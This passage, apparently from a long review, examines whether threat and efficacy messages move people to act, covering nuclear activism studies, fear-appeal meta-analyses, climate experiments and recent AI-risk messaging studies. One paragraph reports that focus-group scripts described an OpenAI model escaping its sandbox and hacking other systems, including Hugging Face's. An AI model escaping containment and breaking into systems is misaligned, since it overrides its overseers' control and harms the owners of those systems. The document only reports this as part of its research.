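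Belief in a group's effect can therefore rationally motivate an individual, provided she cares about other people. If she comes to think the movement would lower the risk by two percentage points instead of one, her own share of the reduction doubles. If she thinks the movement is useless, her share is zero. Fiske defended inactive citizens because their chance of affecting the outcome was tiny, which is a good defense of a selfish person but a weaker one of somebody who would risk her life for a stranger.

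The calculation also shows a problem with asking people whether they "can" reduce the threat. The letter-writer in the example should disagree that she can, since one in a hundred million is negligible by ordinary standards, yet she still has an excellent reason to write. A person who thinks like this would score low on individual efficacy but attend meetings regularly. Others act without calculating, because they think everyone should do a fair share or because their friends are taking part. The social influences and moral responsibility in Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr's survey may reflect such motives.

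### When attitude predicted action and efficacy did not

People who believe they can affect nuclear policy may push for either disarmament or deterrence. *Preventing Nuclear War* (Axelrod and Newton, 1991) allowed for this by examining beliefs and attitudes as predictors of both "disarmist" and "deterrentist" behavior. A man who writes to his senator in support of a new missile may sincerely think he is preventing a war. He could score very high on nuclear efficacy and report no antinuclear activism.

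Horvath (1996), in *Antinuclear and Pronuclear Empowerment and Activism*, also studied both sides. He presented undergraduates with problem situations on a computer and recorded which actions they endorsed and how confident they were that their decisions were correct. He also measured how often they had antinuclear or pronuclear thoughts. Thoughts, intended actions and confidence all helped to predict antinuclear activism, whereas only thoughts predicted pronuclear activism. Horvath concluded that empowerment is specific to an issue and a group. However, he measured students' confidence that they had chosen correctly, which differs from believing that the choice will have an effect. The activism he measured had also taken place earlier, so it may have given the students their confidence.

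Among people who have already joined an organization, the direction is presumably less in doubt. But a survey of members can still mislead if it reports only a multiple R, the correlation between people's actual activism and the best prediction from all the measured factors combined. Suppose the multiple R is 0.62 (an invented figure). Squaring it gives 0.38, so the factors together account for about 38 percent of the differences in activism. That would be high for a survey, but it doesn't show how much any one belief contributes. If a factor other than efficacy correlated with activism at 0.60 by itself, it would account for 36 percent, leaving about 2 percent for efficacy and all the remaining factors to add. A sample of members also can't show why most people never join.

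The clearest negative result came at the end of the period, when Fox-Cardamone and colleagues tested a modified version of Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior. In that theory, people's intentions depend on their attitude toward an action, on social norms (whether they think others would support it) and on how much control they think they have. The researchers measured students' antinuclear attitudes, norms and efficacy by questionnaire, asked about their intentions and then gave them several chances to take antinuclear action. Attitude predicted both intentions and behavior, but efficacy and norms predicted neither.

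This result counts against the view that efficacy is the main difference between activists and other people. The study also had an advantage over most of the surveys, because the researchers offered people actions to take and didn't rely only on memory. But the result has several possible explanations, with different implications for campaigners.

The most interesting one is that attitude had already absorbed efficacy. In Ajzen's theory, people's attitude toward an action depends on what they expect it to achieve. A student who thinks that petitions work will think better of signing one. The researchers used regression, which estimates what each belief adds when the others stay fixed. Suppose that attitude correlates with intention at 0.50, efficacy correlates with intention at 0.30, and attitude and efficacy correlate with each other at 0.60. The regression coefficient for efficacy, in standard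 deviations, is

(0.30 − 0.50 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.

Efficacy adds nothing to the prediction of intentions once attitudes are included, but regression on a questionnaire can't distinguish between two explanations for this. Efficacy might make attitudes more favorable, in which case a message that raised it would also raise intentions. Or people who already hated nuclear weapons might have persuaded themselves that protest works, and a message about efficacy would then do nothing.

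Another possible explanation is a lack of compatibility between the measures. Fox-Cardamone and colleagues found that attitudes toward specific antinuclear behaviors explained more than general attitudes toward nuclear war and weapons. If they asked about attitudes toward single actions but about efficacy only in the nuclear arena as a whole, the comparison unfairly favored attitudes. Schatz's results fit this explanation, since nuclear efficacy had its clearest advantage when his statements named actions.

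Low statistical power and answers that varied little could also explain the null result. By 2000 the Cold War had been over for a decade, and students who rarely thought about nuclear weapons may have had no settled opinion on whether they could do anything about them. The study also found no effect of norms, which makes its null result for efficacy somewhat less convincing, because social influences had distinguished activists from inactive people in Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr's survey. Either the study missed relationships that exist, or the situation was unusual.

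I suspect that the situation mattered a good deal.

A student given a petition during an experiment can sign it in seconds, without considering what her friends would think or whether her signature will achieve anything. She would probably consider such things before giving up an evening every week to a peace group.

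## What later research found about threat and efficacy (1992–2026)

Studies of nuclear activism mostly treated threat and efficacy as separate influences on action. In 1992 the American communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that frightening people can have opposite effects, depending on whether they think they can do anything about the danger. Her extended parallel process model combines the judgments of threat and response in Rogers's theory with Leventhal's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it, to predict which of the two a person will do.

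### Danger control and fear control

In Witte's model, people who receive a warning first judge the threat. If it looks trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. People who answer yes to both act on the danger. People who don't think they can avert it can still get rid of the fear, for example by changing the channel or deciding that the message exaggerates. Witte argued that thoughts about the threat and the remedy lead people to accept a message, whereas fear itself leads them to reject it.

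Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* describes this as the most frequently used theory of fear appeals today. The next table contrasts it with the simpler idea that threat and efficacy have separate effects. The numbers are invented ratings of intention to act, from 0 to 10.

| | Threat looks small | Threat looks great |
|---|---|---|
| Action looks useless | Separate effects: 2. Witte: 2 | Separate effects: 4. Witte: 1 |
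| Action looks useful | Separate effects: 4. Witte: 2 | Separate effects: 6. Witte: 6 |

If threat and efficacy have separate effects, a greater threat adds 2 points to intentions in either row. In Witte's model, it raises intentions from 2 to 6 among people who think action is useful and lowers them from 2 to 1 among people who don't. An experimenter who averaged the two rows would find that threat raised intentions by 1.5 points, and might recommend the message to a campaign whose audience is all in the top row. Rogers's multiplicative formula of 1975 also made the effect of threat depend on efficacy, but under that formula a frightening message would at worst have no effect.

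By Fiske's account, most Americans in the 1980s belonged in the top right cell. Under Witte's model, *The Day After* should therefore have weakened people's intentions to act against nuclear war, but Schofield and Pavelchak found that those intentions rose.

Later tests have supported the model's account of danger control better than its account of fear control. *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy on College Students' Social Distancing*, by Roberto, Zhou and Lu, surveyed 164 American students in early April 2020 and again 30 days later. Students who saw a greater threat from COVID-19 were more afraid. Those who were more afraid, or who thought social distancing was easy and effective, had stronger intentions to keep their distance, and these intentions predicted what they reported doing a month later. But the more frightened students were less likely to tune out news about the virus,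 whereas Witte's model predicts that they would be more likely to. The paper also cites a 2012 review by Lucy Popova, which found seven studies that tested whether fear causes defensive reactions. Two supported the prediction, two contradicted it and three gave mixed results.

The pandemic survey was a weak test of fear control, because most of the students thought distancing was both easy and effective. Few of them had the doubts that Witte expects to make frightened people reject a message.

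### Whether threat without efficacy fails or backfires

Practitioners often learn a strong version of Witte's prediction. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* warns that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk, meaning that people act less than they would have without the message. Researchers have tried to settle the matter with meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They usually express the result as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

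Two meta-analyses of protection motivation theory appeared in 2000, one by Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers and one by Milne, Sheeran and Orbell. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, cite both as evidence that it helps to tell people how to cope with a threat. They also cite the Floyd meta-analysis for the finding that response efficacy predicts intentions better than the emotion of fear does. The common summary of the nuclear studies sounds similar, but it concerns perceived severity rather than fear. Someone can judge that a nuclear war would be as bad as anything could be without feeling afraid at the time.

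Later reviewers asked more directly what efficacy adds to a threat. De Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit (2007) tested whether information about severity works better when paired with information that the response is effective. Sheeran and colleagues (2014) compared interventions that raised both people's sense of risk and their efficacy with those that raised only their sense of risk. The two reviews that disagree most are *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) and *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015). The table gives their results as Bigsby and Albarracín compiled them in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022).

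| Review | What it compared | Outcome | *d* | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Hoog and colleagues | Extra effect of severity when the message says the response works | Behavior | 0.09, not significant | Not given |
| Peters and colleagues | Strong fear appeals with high efficacy, against the same with low efficacy | Behavior | 0.31 | 6 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Raising response efficacy as well as risk | Intention and behavior | 0.38 | 8 |
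| Sheeran and colleagues | Raising both kinds of efficacy as well as risk | Intention and behavior | 0.98 | 7 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Strong fear appeals with an efficacy statement, against weak fear appeals | Attitude, intention and behavior | 0.43 | 92 |

Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior. In the six that qualified, threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. Three of the same researchers, with Loes Kessels, argued in *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014) that experimental evidence counts against using threatening health information.

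Tannenbaum and colleagues included far more studies. Their review covered 127 articles and 248 samples, with over 27,000 people in experiments from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). The average effect of a fear appeal was 0.29. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said they could identify no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

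Their figures also allow a rough estimate for messages without an efficacy statement. If 92 of the 248 samples averaged 0.43 and all 248 averaged 0.29, and if every sample counts equally, the other 156 averaged

(248 × 0.29 − 92 × 0.43) / 156 ≈ 0.21.

A threat alone therefore seems to do about half as much good as a threat with a remedy, but it still does some good.

The two reviews contradict each other less than the debate about them suggests. In the six studies, threat without efficacy did not work, but six studies are too few to show whether it also does harm. The larger review includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behavior. A 2018 restatement of the case against fear appeals, by Kok, Peters and others, drew at least seven published comments.

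The reviews also differ in a way that matters a good deal for nuclear war. A message that doesn't mention efficacy leaves people with their existing beliefs about it. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows that quitting would help, so she sees a threat with a remedy. An American who saw a picture of a burning city in 1983 would mostly have fallen back on the belief that nothing could be done. The positive average for messages without efficacy statements comes mainly from people who, like the smoker, already know of a remedy.

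### Does the message need to say "you can do it"?

Bigsby and Albarracín separated the two kinds of efficacy in protection motivation theory, which most earlier reviewers had combined. They started from Tannenbaum's list of studies, searched for more up to September 2019 and ended with 84 manuscripts, with 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants. Each experiment compared a fear appeal with a weaker one, a neutral message or no message, and measured intentions, behavior or both.

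Trained coders read each message or a description of it. They recorded whether it said that the action works, said that it doesn't, or left the question open. They did the same for whether the reader could carry out the action. In one experiment about HIV, for example, some people were told that condoms prevent infection and others that infection is possible even with a condom.

Fear appeals had an overall effect of 0.31, which means about 62 percent of people who saw one scored above the comparison group's average. The table gives the effect by type of message, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

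| Information in the fear appeal | Encouraging | None | Discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the action work? (response efficacy) | 0.35 (81) | 0.18 (60) | 0.23 (17) |
| Can the reader do it? (self-efficacy) | 0.29 (44) | 0.31 (104) | 0.09 (10) |

The effect roughly doubled when the message said that the action works. Telling people that they could take the action made no visible difference. Even the discouraging messages did not backfire on average, although there were few of them and their effect of 0.09 could easily be zero. One possible explanation, which Bigsby and Albarracín raise, is that experimenters put more effort into the fear appeal than into the comparison message.

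The doubling comes from comparing different experiments, and those whose messages promised a working remedy may have differed in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín therefore also looked at 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, in which experimenters varied efficacy information within strong fear appeals. The information had a large effect of 0.79. The effect was 0.73 when the messages varied only response efficacy and 0.81 when they varied both kinds of efficacy.

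They concluded that self-efficacy information adds little. This seems too confident. The difference between the two figures is 0.08, and their standard errors of 0.28 and 0.19 put the plausible range at

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.28² + 0.19²), or from about −0.58 to 0.74.

These data are equally consistent with a large benefit from self-efficacy information and with no benefit. Only one of the 84 manuscripts reported an experiment that varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy. Sheeran and colleagues' figures do suggest a benefit, since interventions that raised both kinds of efficacy did much better than those that raised response efficacy alone.

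The result also concerns the content of messages rather than people's beliefs. Maddux and Rogers's smokers were more likely to intend to quit if the essays described the habit as controllable. Many readers of other messages may already have believed they could do what was recommended, such as putting on a seat belt.

Moussaoui and colleagues had a similar problem. They randomly assigned 230 people, most of them in Mexico, to one of three versions of an online Red Cross course on preventing heart disease, cancer and other chronic diseases. One version covered only the threat. The other two added the benefits of healthier habits and practical advice, such as how to do squats, either before or after the threat. The versions did not differ significantly in their effect on perceived efficacy, perceived threat or intentions to change. Yet across all three groups, people with higher perceived efficacy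 had stronger intentions. Someone with only survey data from these people would have had reason to recommend an efficacy campaign, even though adding efficacy material to the course had made no significant difference.

### From health to politics

About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection concerned health. The effect varied widely by topic. It was 0.55 for cancer, 0.27 for smoking, and only 0.06 for the environment and social concerns, the category closest to politics. The last figure comes from 11 comparisons with 2,228 people, and it means that about 52 percent of those who saw the fear appeal scored above the comparison group's average.

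There are good reasons to expect such a gap. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that a tetanus vaccine works and will protect her, but a campaigner can't say the same of a letter to Congress. Millions of Americans also thought that nuclear weapons kept them safe, whereas almost no one sees a benefit in tetanus.

The health experiments show that claims about a remedy can change people's intentions when people believe those claims. They can't show what a campaigner should say if the remedy is uncertain, or whether a reader convinced that a movement can win will join it rather than leave the work to others.

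The health studies also provide little evidence about behavior. The review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. That study compared flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake, much as in the 1965 experiment by Leventhal, Singer and Jones. The messages in such experiments usually frighten people. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a correlation of 0.64 between threatening messages about driving and reported fear, compared with an average of 0.36 in Boster and Mongeau's older collection.

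### Seven experiments on climate change

Climate change is a better stand-in for nuclear war than smoking is, because it endangers everyone and no individual can stop it. In *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation*, Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe (2024) combined seven online experiments they had run between 2020 and 2022 with 3,761 American adults. The messages differed, but unlike the nuclear studies, all seven experiments used nearly the same questions about threat, efficacy and intentions.

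Threat and efficacy both predicted people's intentions to act on climate change. The table gives the regression coefficients, in standard deviations.

| | Everyone | People who deny human-caused climate change | People who acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Efficacy | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Extra variation explained by letting the two interact | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

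Neither threat nor efficacy is clearly the stronger predictor of action. Frantz and colleagues also mention research on people already coping with droughts or severe storms, in which threat tended to predict action more strongly. Neither finding fits a general rule that efficacy matters more.

The experiments can't test the rule about severity directly, though, because the researchers followed common practice and averaged severity and likelihood into one threat score. They also averaged the two kinds of efficacy into one efficacy score. As with Wolf, Gregory and Stephan's combinations, a reader can't tell which half of each score was predictive.

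The interaction between threat and efficacy was real but very small. Among people who denied climate change, threat mattered more when efficacy was high, as Witte would predict, but among those who acknowledged it, threat mattered less when efficacy was high. For most purposes, adding the two beliefs describes these people almost as well as including their interaction, which is also what Rogers found in 1985.

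Frantz and colleagues expected collective efficacy to matter more than personal efficacy for a shared problem, but personal beliefs predicted intentions better. Adding the collective questions raised the explained variation only from 46.2 to 46.8 percent. They suggest this is because Americans are unusually individualistic, and point to a study of water shortages in Iran in which collective efficacy did better. The wording may also matter, because their collective questions asked how effective it would be for "people in general" to address climate change, not a group the respondent might join. The list of intended actions was also mixed, including both flying less and writing to an elected official.

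### When the message does not move the intention

The experiments were less encouraging for campaigners than the correlations. In one, people read how quickly the air had cleared in two Indian cities during the COVID-19 lockdown. In others, they imagined a good or bad future, read about scientists whose predictions had come true, or read that climate change harms communities of color most. Messages meant to raise perceived threat or efficacy did so by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, but when the researchers pooled all seven experiments, they found no effect on intentions.

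That null result is less damaging to the theory than it looks. Suppose that efficacy really causes intentions, and at the full strength of its coefficient. A message that raises efficacy by 0.21 standard deviations should then raise intentions by only

0.21 × 0.33 ≈ 0.07.

An experimenter would need about 6,400 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this small. Frantz and colleagues had 3,761 spread over many conditions, so they would probably have missed it. Even if the theory is right, a difference this small means that a message of this kind does very little for a campaigner.

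None of the messages said that writing to a politician or joining a group works, so stronger or more specific messages might do better. Frantz and colleagues cite one recent study in which messages changed people's beliefs about climate threat and efficacy, which increased support for climate policies. But they also summarize a review by Kothe and colleagues of 22 studies of environmental behavior. Seventeen of those studies were purely correlational, and the few experiments had mixed success in changing beliefs about threat or efficacy.

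In the pooled data, people who received the efficacy messages rated the threat slightly lower than the other groups did. The differences were close to the usual threshold for significance, so they may be due to chance. The result is still a concern for people who write hopeful messages, because a reader who learns that Delhi's air cleared within weeks might reasonably conclude that pollution is less of a problem than she had thought.

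### What has happened to the nuclear findings

The theory has had many later tests in health and some on the environment, but hardly any on nuclear war. Among the 256 articles that Kause and colleagues mapped, published between 1987 and January 2024, they list only three that used protection motivation theory to predict nuclear activism. Axelrod and Newton wrote one and McKenzie-Mohr and Dyal another, both in 1991, and Horvath's followed in 1996. (Wolf, Gregory and Stephan's test came out in 1986, before the period they covered.)

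Only nine of the 256 articles sampled activists, and only 22 percent reported representative samples of the general population. Of the 643,803 participants, 284,012 came from a single analysis of votes in referendums on a nuclear freeze.

Four of the studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had put their hypotheses and planned analyses on record in advance. Few psychologists did this before the 2010s, so its absence is no mark against the older researchers in particular. It does make their results harder to interpret. Suppose that a researcher has five measures of efficacy and two of action, and that none of them is really related. If the ten tests are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is

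1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A reader who sees only the significant result can't tell how many others there were. This is a particular problem for research on nuclear efficacy, where researchers measured many versions of the belief on many different scales. Only ten of the 256 articles used validated scales to measure action. Kause and colleagues add that even those scales rely on self-reports, which may exaggerate the link between beliefs and behavior.

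I would therefore treat the nuclear findings as plausible but unconfirmed. The climate data are consistent with the claim that people who think their actions can reduce a shared danger are more likely to say they will act, so I have most confidence in that claim. I am much less confident that efficacy predicts intentions better than severity does, or that a message which raises efficacy will bring people out to protest.

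Interest in nuclear weapons has revived since 2020, but mostly among political scientists, who tend to study when the public would approve of using the weapons or which nuclear policies it supports. Kause and colleagues list no article from those years that used protection motivation theory to predict activism, and one of the gaps they identify in the field is a lack of up-to-date studies of action. The closest replication of Fox and Schofield's petition experiment still appears to be a 2000 study by Fox-Cardamone and colleagues, in which efficacy did not predict what students did.

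## What studies of AI-risk messages have measured (2023–2026)

Researchers have started to test AI-risk messages directly, so campaigners who warn about advanced AI don't have to rely on analogies with nuclear war. Most of these tests measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, or which rules they support. Few measure whether people think they can do anything about the risk, and fewer still record what people do.

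### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the danger of superhuman AI. He summarized his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

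| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the same risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

People's answers changed less than the medians did. Each person chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so "40–60%" became 50 and "60–80%" became 70. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so if 44 people had already chosen a range above 60 percent, one more person moving up would have raised the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only 6.4 points, and 61 percent of people chose the same range both times. The share who agreed on global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, an increase of two people, though 11 more people than before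 agreed strongly.

This audience was already unusually worried. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of the US public had agreed with the same sentence about global priority and 26 percent had disagreed. Self-selection doesn't explain the change, because the comparison is between each person's own answers before and after. But it limits whom the result describes, since people who find the subject silly probably wouldn't have spent an evening on it.

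The missing control group is a problem for a different reason. Without people who answered twice but heard another talk, one can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from politeness toward the speaker, or from an hour spent thinking about AI. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the mean rise would shrink to

6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points.

One pattern suggests that the arguments had some effect. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the topic before and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal, but fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts. These differences would make sense if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others, although politeness might also vary with expertise.

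In protection motivation theory's terms, the main question measured only likelihood. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which is close to Rogers's definition of likelihood as the probability of the event if nobody acts. They did not ask whether regulation would work, or whether the attendees could help bring it about or planned to do anything.

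### Likelihood and severity

Earlier tests had the same weakness. *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each from the American and Dutch public. Respondents estimated the risk of human extinction from AI before and after an article or video, and the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave people explainers that took about three minutes to read, and 79 percent said afterwards that they had become more concerned. At Harvard, only 33 percent gave a higher estimate after an hour. The audiences and questions differed, but people may also be more likely to say they have changed their minds than to give a different answer when asked the same question again.

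In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three preregistered experiments that used random assignment, which allows firmer conclusions. They ran the experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, a much smaller share of the scale. That rise was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

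They tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation, and found no consistent evidence that it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such talk could still divert institutions' attention and money, which this finding doesn't rule out.

Hoes and Gilardi's later experiments also measured likelihood and severity separately, which many studies of fear appeals do not. Participants rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. They thought existential risks much less likely than immediate harms but rated their impact about the same. This is strange if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps they weren't, or perhaps the ten-point scale left too little room to show a difference. Americans in the 1980s, by contrast, readily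 described a nuclear war that left no survivors. So it would be rash to assume that everyone already considers an AI catastrophe as bad as anything could be.

Fear can raise people's sense of the risk. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an unpublished Oxford master's dissertation with about 1,200 American participants. One group read a frightening article about AI risk, another read a hopeful one describing promising efforts to reduce the risk, and a third read one that moved from fear to hope. A fourth group served as a control. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. After the frightening article, 9 percent of people chose the highest of seven risk levels, compared with 2 percent of the control group. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect.

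Counterarguments may matter more than tone. According to *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary from PulseAugur, about 570 people read arguments for AI risk. Without counterarguments, their estimates of the risk rose by 1.3 percent on average. When they saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The summary is a weak source, but the small rise contrasts with Harvard, where Soares could answer objections in person.

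### Support for regulation

In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) examined two possible reasons for supporting AI rules: fear of AI and the belief that present rules are too weak. They did not examine a third, the belief that new rules would work. They used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany to fit a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each answer to the answers that help to predict it. In their diagram, the fear that AI will become uncontrollable leads to a judgment of the European Union's AI regulation, then still a proposal, and that judgment leads to support for legal requirements.

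| View of the EU regulation | Share of people | Support legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |

Cremaschi and colleagues report that this judgment explains 32.9 percent of the variance in support, more than any other factor. The figure is easy to misread. A reader can calculate from the table how much the judgment says about people's actual answers, by squaring each group's distance from the overall support of 90 percent, weighting the squares by the groups' sizes and dividing the sum by the total variance:

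(0.32 × 0.03² + 0.49 × 0.02² + 0.08 × 0.02² + 0.11 × 0.17²) / (0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.04.

With unrounded figures, the result is about 4.5 percent. The published 32.9 percent presumably applies to differences in the support the network predicts, which are much smaller than the differences among real people.

The effect of fear on support is even smaller. Among people who strongly feared uncontrollable AI, 48 percent thought the regulation too weak, compared with 14 percent of those who somewhat disagreed that AI would become uncontrollable. If fear affects support only by making people think the regulation is too weak, these percentages imply support of about 91 percent in the first group and 89 percent in the second. Cause and effect could also be reversed, with people fearing AI because they think the rules are weak. Many of these opinions were probably based on little knowledge, since 77 percent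 of people had not heard of the regulation, yet only 8 percent said they didn't know what they thought of it.

The third reason, that new rules would work, is closer to response efficacy. Someone can think present law is too weak and still doubt that a stricter law would restrain anybody. In Johanna's experiment, all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment had less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two articles smaller than 0.23 standard deviations. Johanna attributes the higher support after the hopeful article partly to readers' belief that regulation would be effective. But the experiment did not vary that belief by itself, so readers who already liked regulation may have rated it as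 more effective. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest after the frightening article.

Support for AI rules is so high that it's a poor measure for comparing messages. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86 percent of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. In Germany, where 90 percent already supported legal requirements, a message could have added at most 10 points. Support for the nuclear freeze was similarly high in the 1980s, though few people acted on it.

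### What campaign groups test

Campaign groups often ask people which message they prefer. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

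A ranking can't support that conclusion. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 12 percent of people to sign a petition, a message about extinction 11 percent, and no message 5 percent. Everyone might still rank extinction last, even though it more than doubled signatures. It is also possible that none of the 18 messages had any effect. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message could affect the theme's average. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which compared messages from prominent people by how compelling voters found them, has the same limitation.

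Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also give a reason to doubt that the winning theme, jobs, would mobilize people. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. Like the survivalists of the 1980s, they often thought it was up to them to protect themselves, in this case by retraining.

The argument against existential messages rests partly on the idea that reminders of death make people defensive. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. They cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilized the public, and suggest that it did so because people remembered Hiroshima and the Second World War. The study they cite, by Schofield and Pavelchak, found stronger intentions to act, but no wave of letters followed the broadcast.

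They have a better case when they say that people struggle to believe in a danger without precedent. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In the first round, a script citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" and hacked into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed implausible to them.

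Participants were not randomly assigned to the two scripts, which also differed in other ways. Still, the October 2025 ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues predates the incident, and messages about existential risk might do better now. In the first round of focus groups, participants supported six specific policy measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the second round, some liberals doubted that companies would obey regulations or that the government could enforce them competently.

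### Who thinks they can influence AI?

Doubts about enforcement are doubts about the government's response. A citizen deciding whether to write a letter must also judge whether citizens can get the government to respond, and whether her own letter would help.

| Test | Comparison | Beliefs about the threat | Policy support | Efficacy | Intention or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | Same people before the event | Likelihood | Global priority only | Not measured | Not measured |
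| Hoes and Gilardi | Random control group | Capability, likelihood, impact | Measured | Not measured | Petition |
| Johanna | Random control group | Risk level, likelihood | Regulation, pause | Regulation only | Plans to read and talk |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Other messages | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Engagious | Earlier script | Discussed in groups | Six measures | Doubts about enforcement | Not reported |

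No published experiment on catastrophic AI risk appears to have varied the threat and a recommended action separately, which a test of Witte's predicted interaction would require. Johanna comes closest, but all three articles in that study described the catastrophic risk, so no group read about remedies without the threat. The remedies were also other people's efforts. A British randomized trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 participants may be an exception. SafeToSay, a tool for checking AI-risk messages, lists the trial among its sources.

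Researchers have applied the two main theories of fear appeals to some of the smaller dangers of AI. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) uses protection motivation theory to study whether students check AI-generated text for errors such as invented references. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) draws on Witte's model to separate information about risk from information about efficacy when people ask a chatbot about their health. In both cases people can protect themselves by checking the answer, but that does not protect them from the dangers of a race between AI companies.

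Survey figures on whether citizens think they can influence how AI is developed are also hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who draw on focus groups and a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. They write that people saw AI as "something that happens to them", but give no percentage. Forty-two percent of the public thought AI developers did not have people's interests and safety in mind. That figure measures trust, and someone who distrusts AI developers may still think voters can restrain them.

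### From concern to action

Both the hopeful and the frightening article in Johanna's experiment slightly strengthened people's intentions to learn more about AI risk and to start a conversation about it within six months. Johanna did not check whether anyone carried out these modest plans.

Hoes and Gilardi gave people a petition for responsible AI development and list signing it among their 19 outcomes. Their article's main text does not report the result, but they have made the data public. The data are worth analyzing because they could show whether headlines about extinction change what people do as well as what they believe.

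A message's effect on beliefs may not predict its effect on action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot about one of eight political issues and could then sign a real British petition by entering their name and email address. The conversations' effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on signing.

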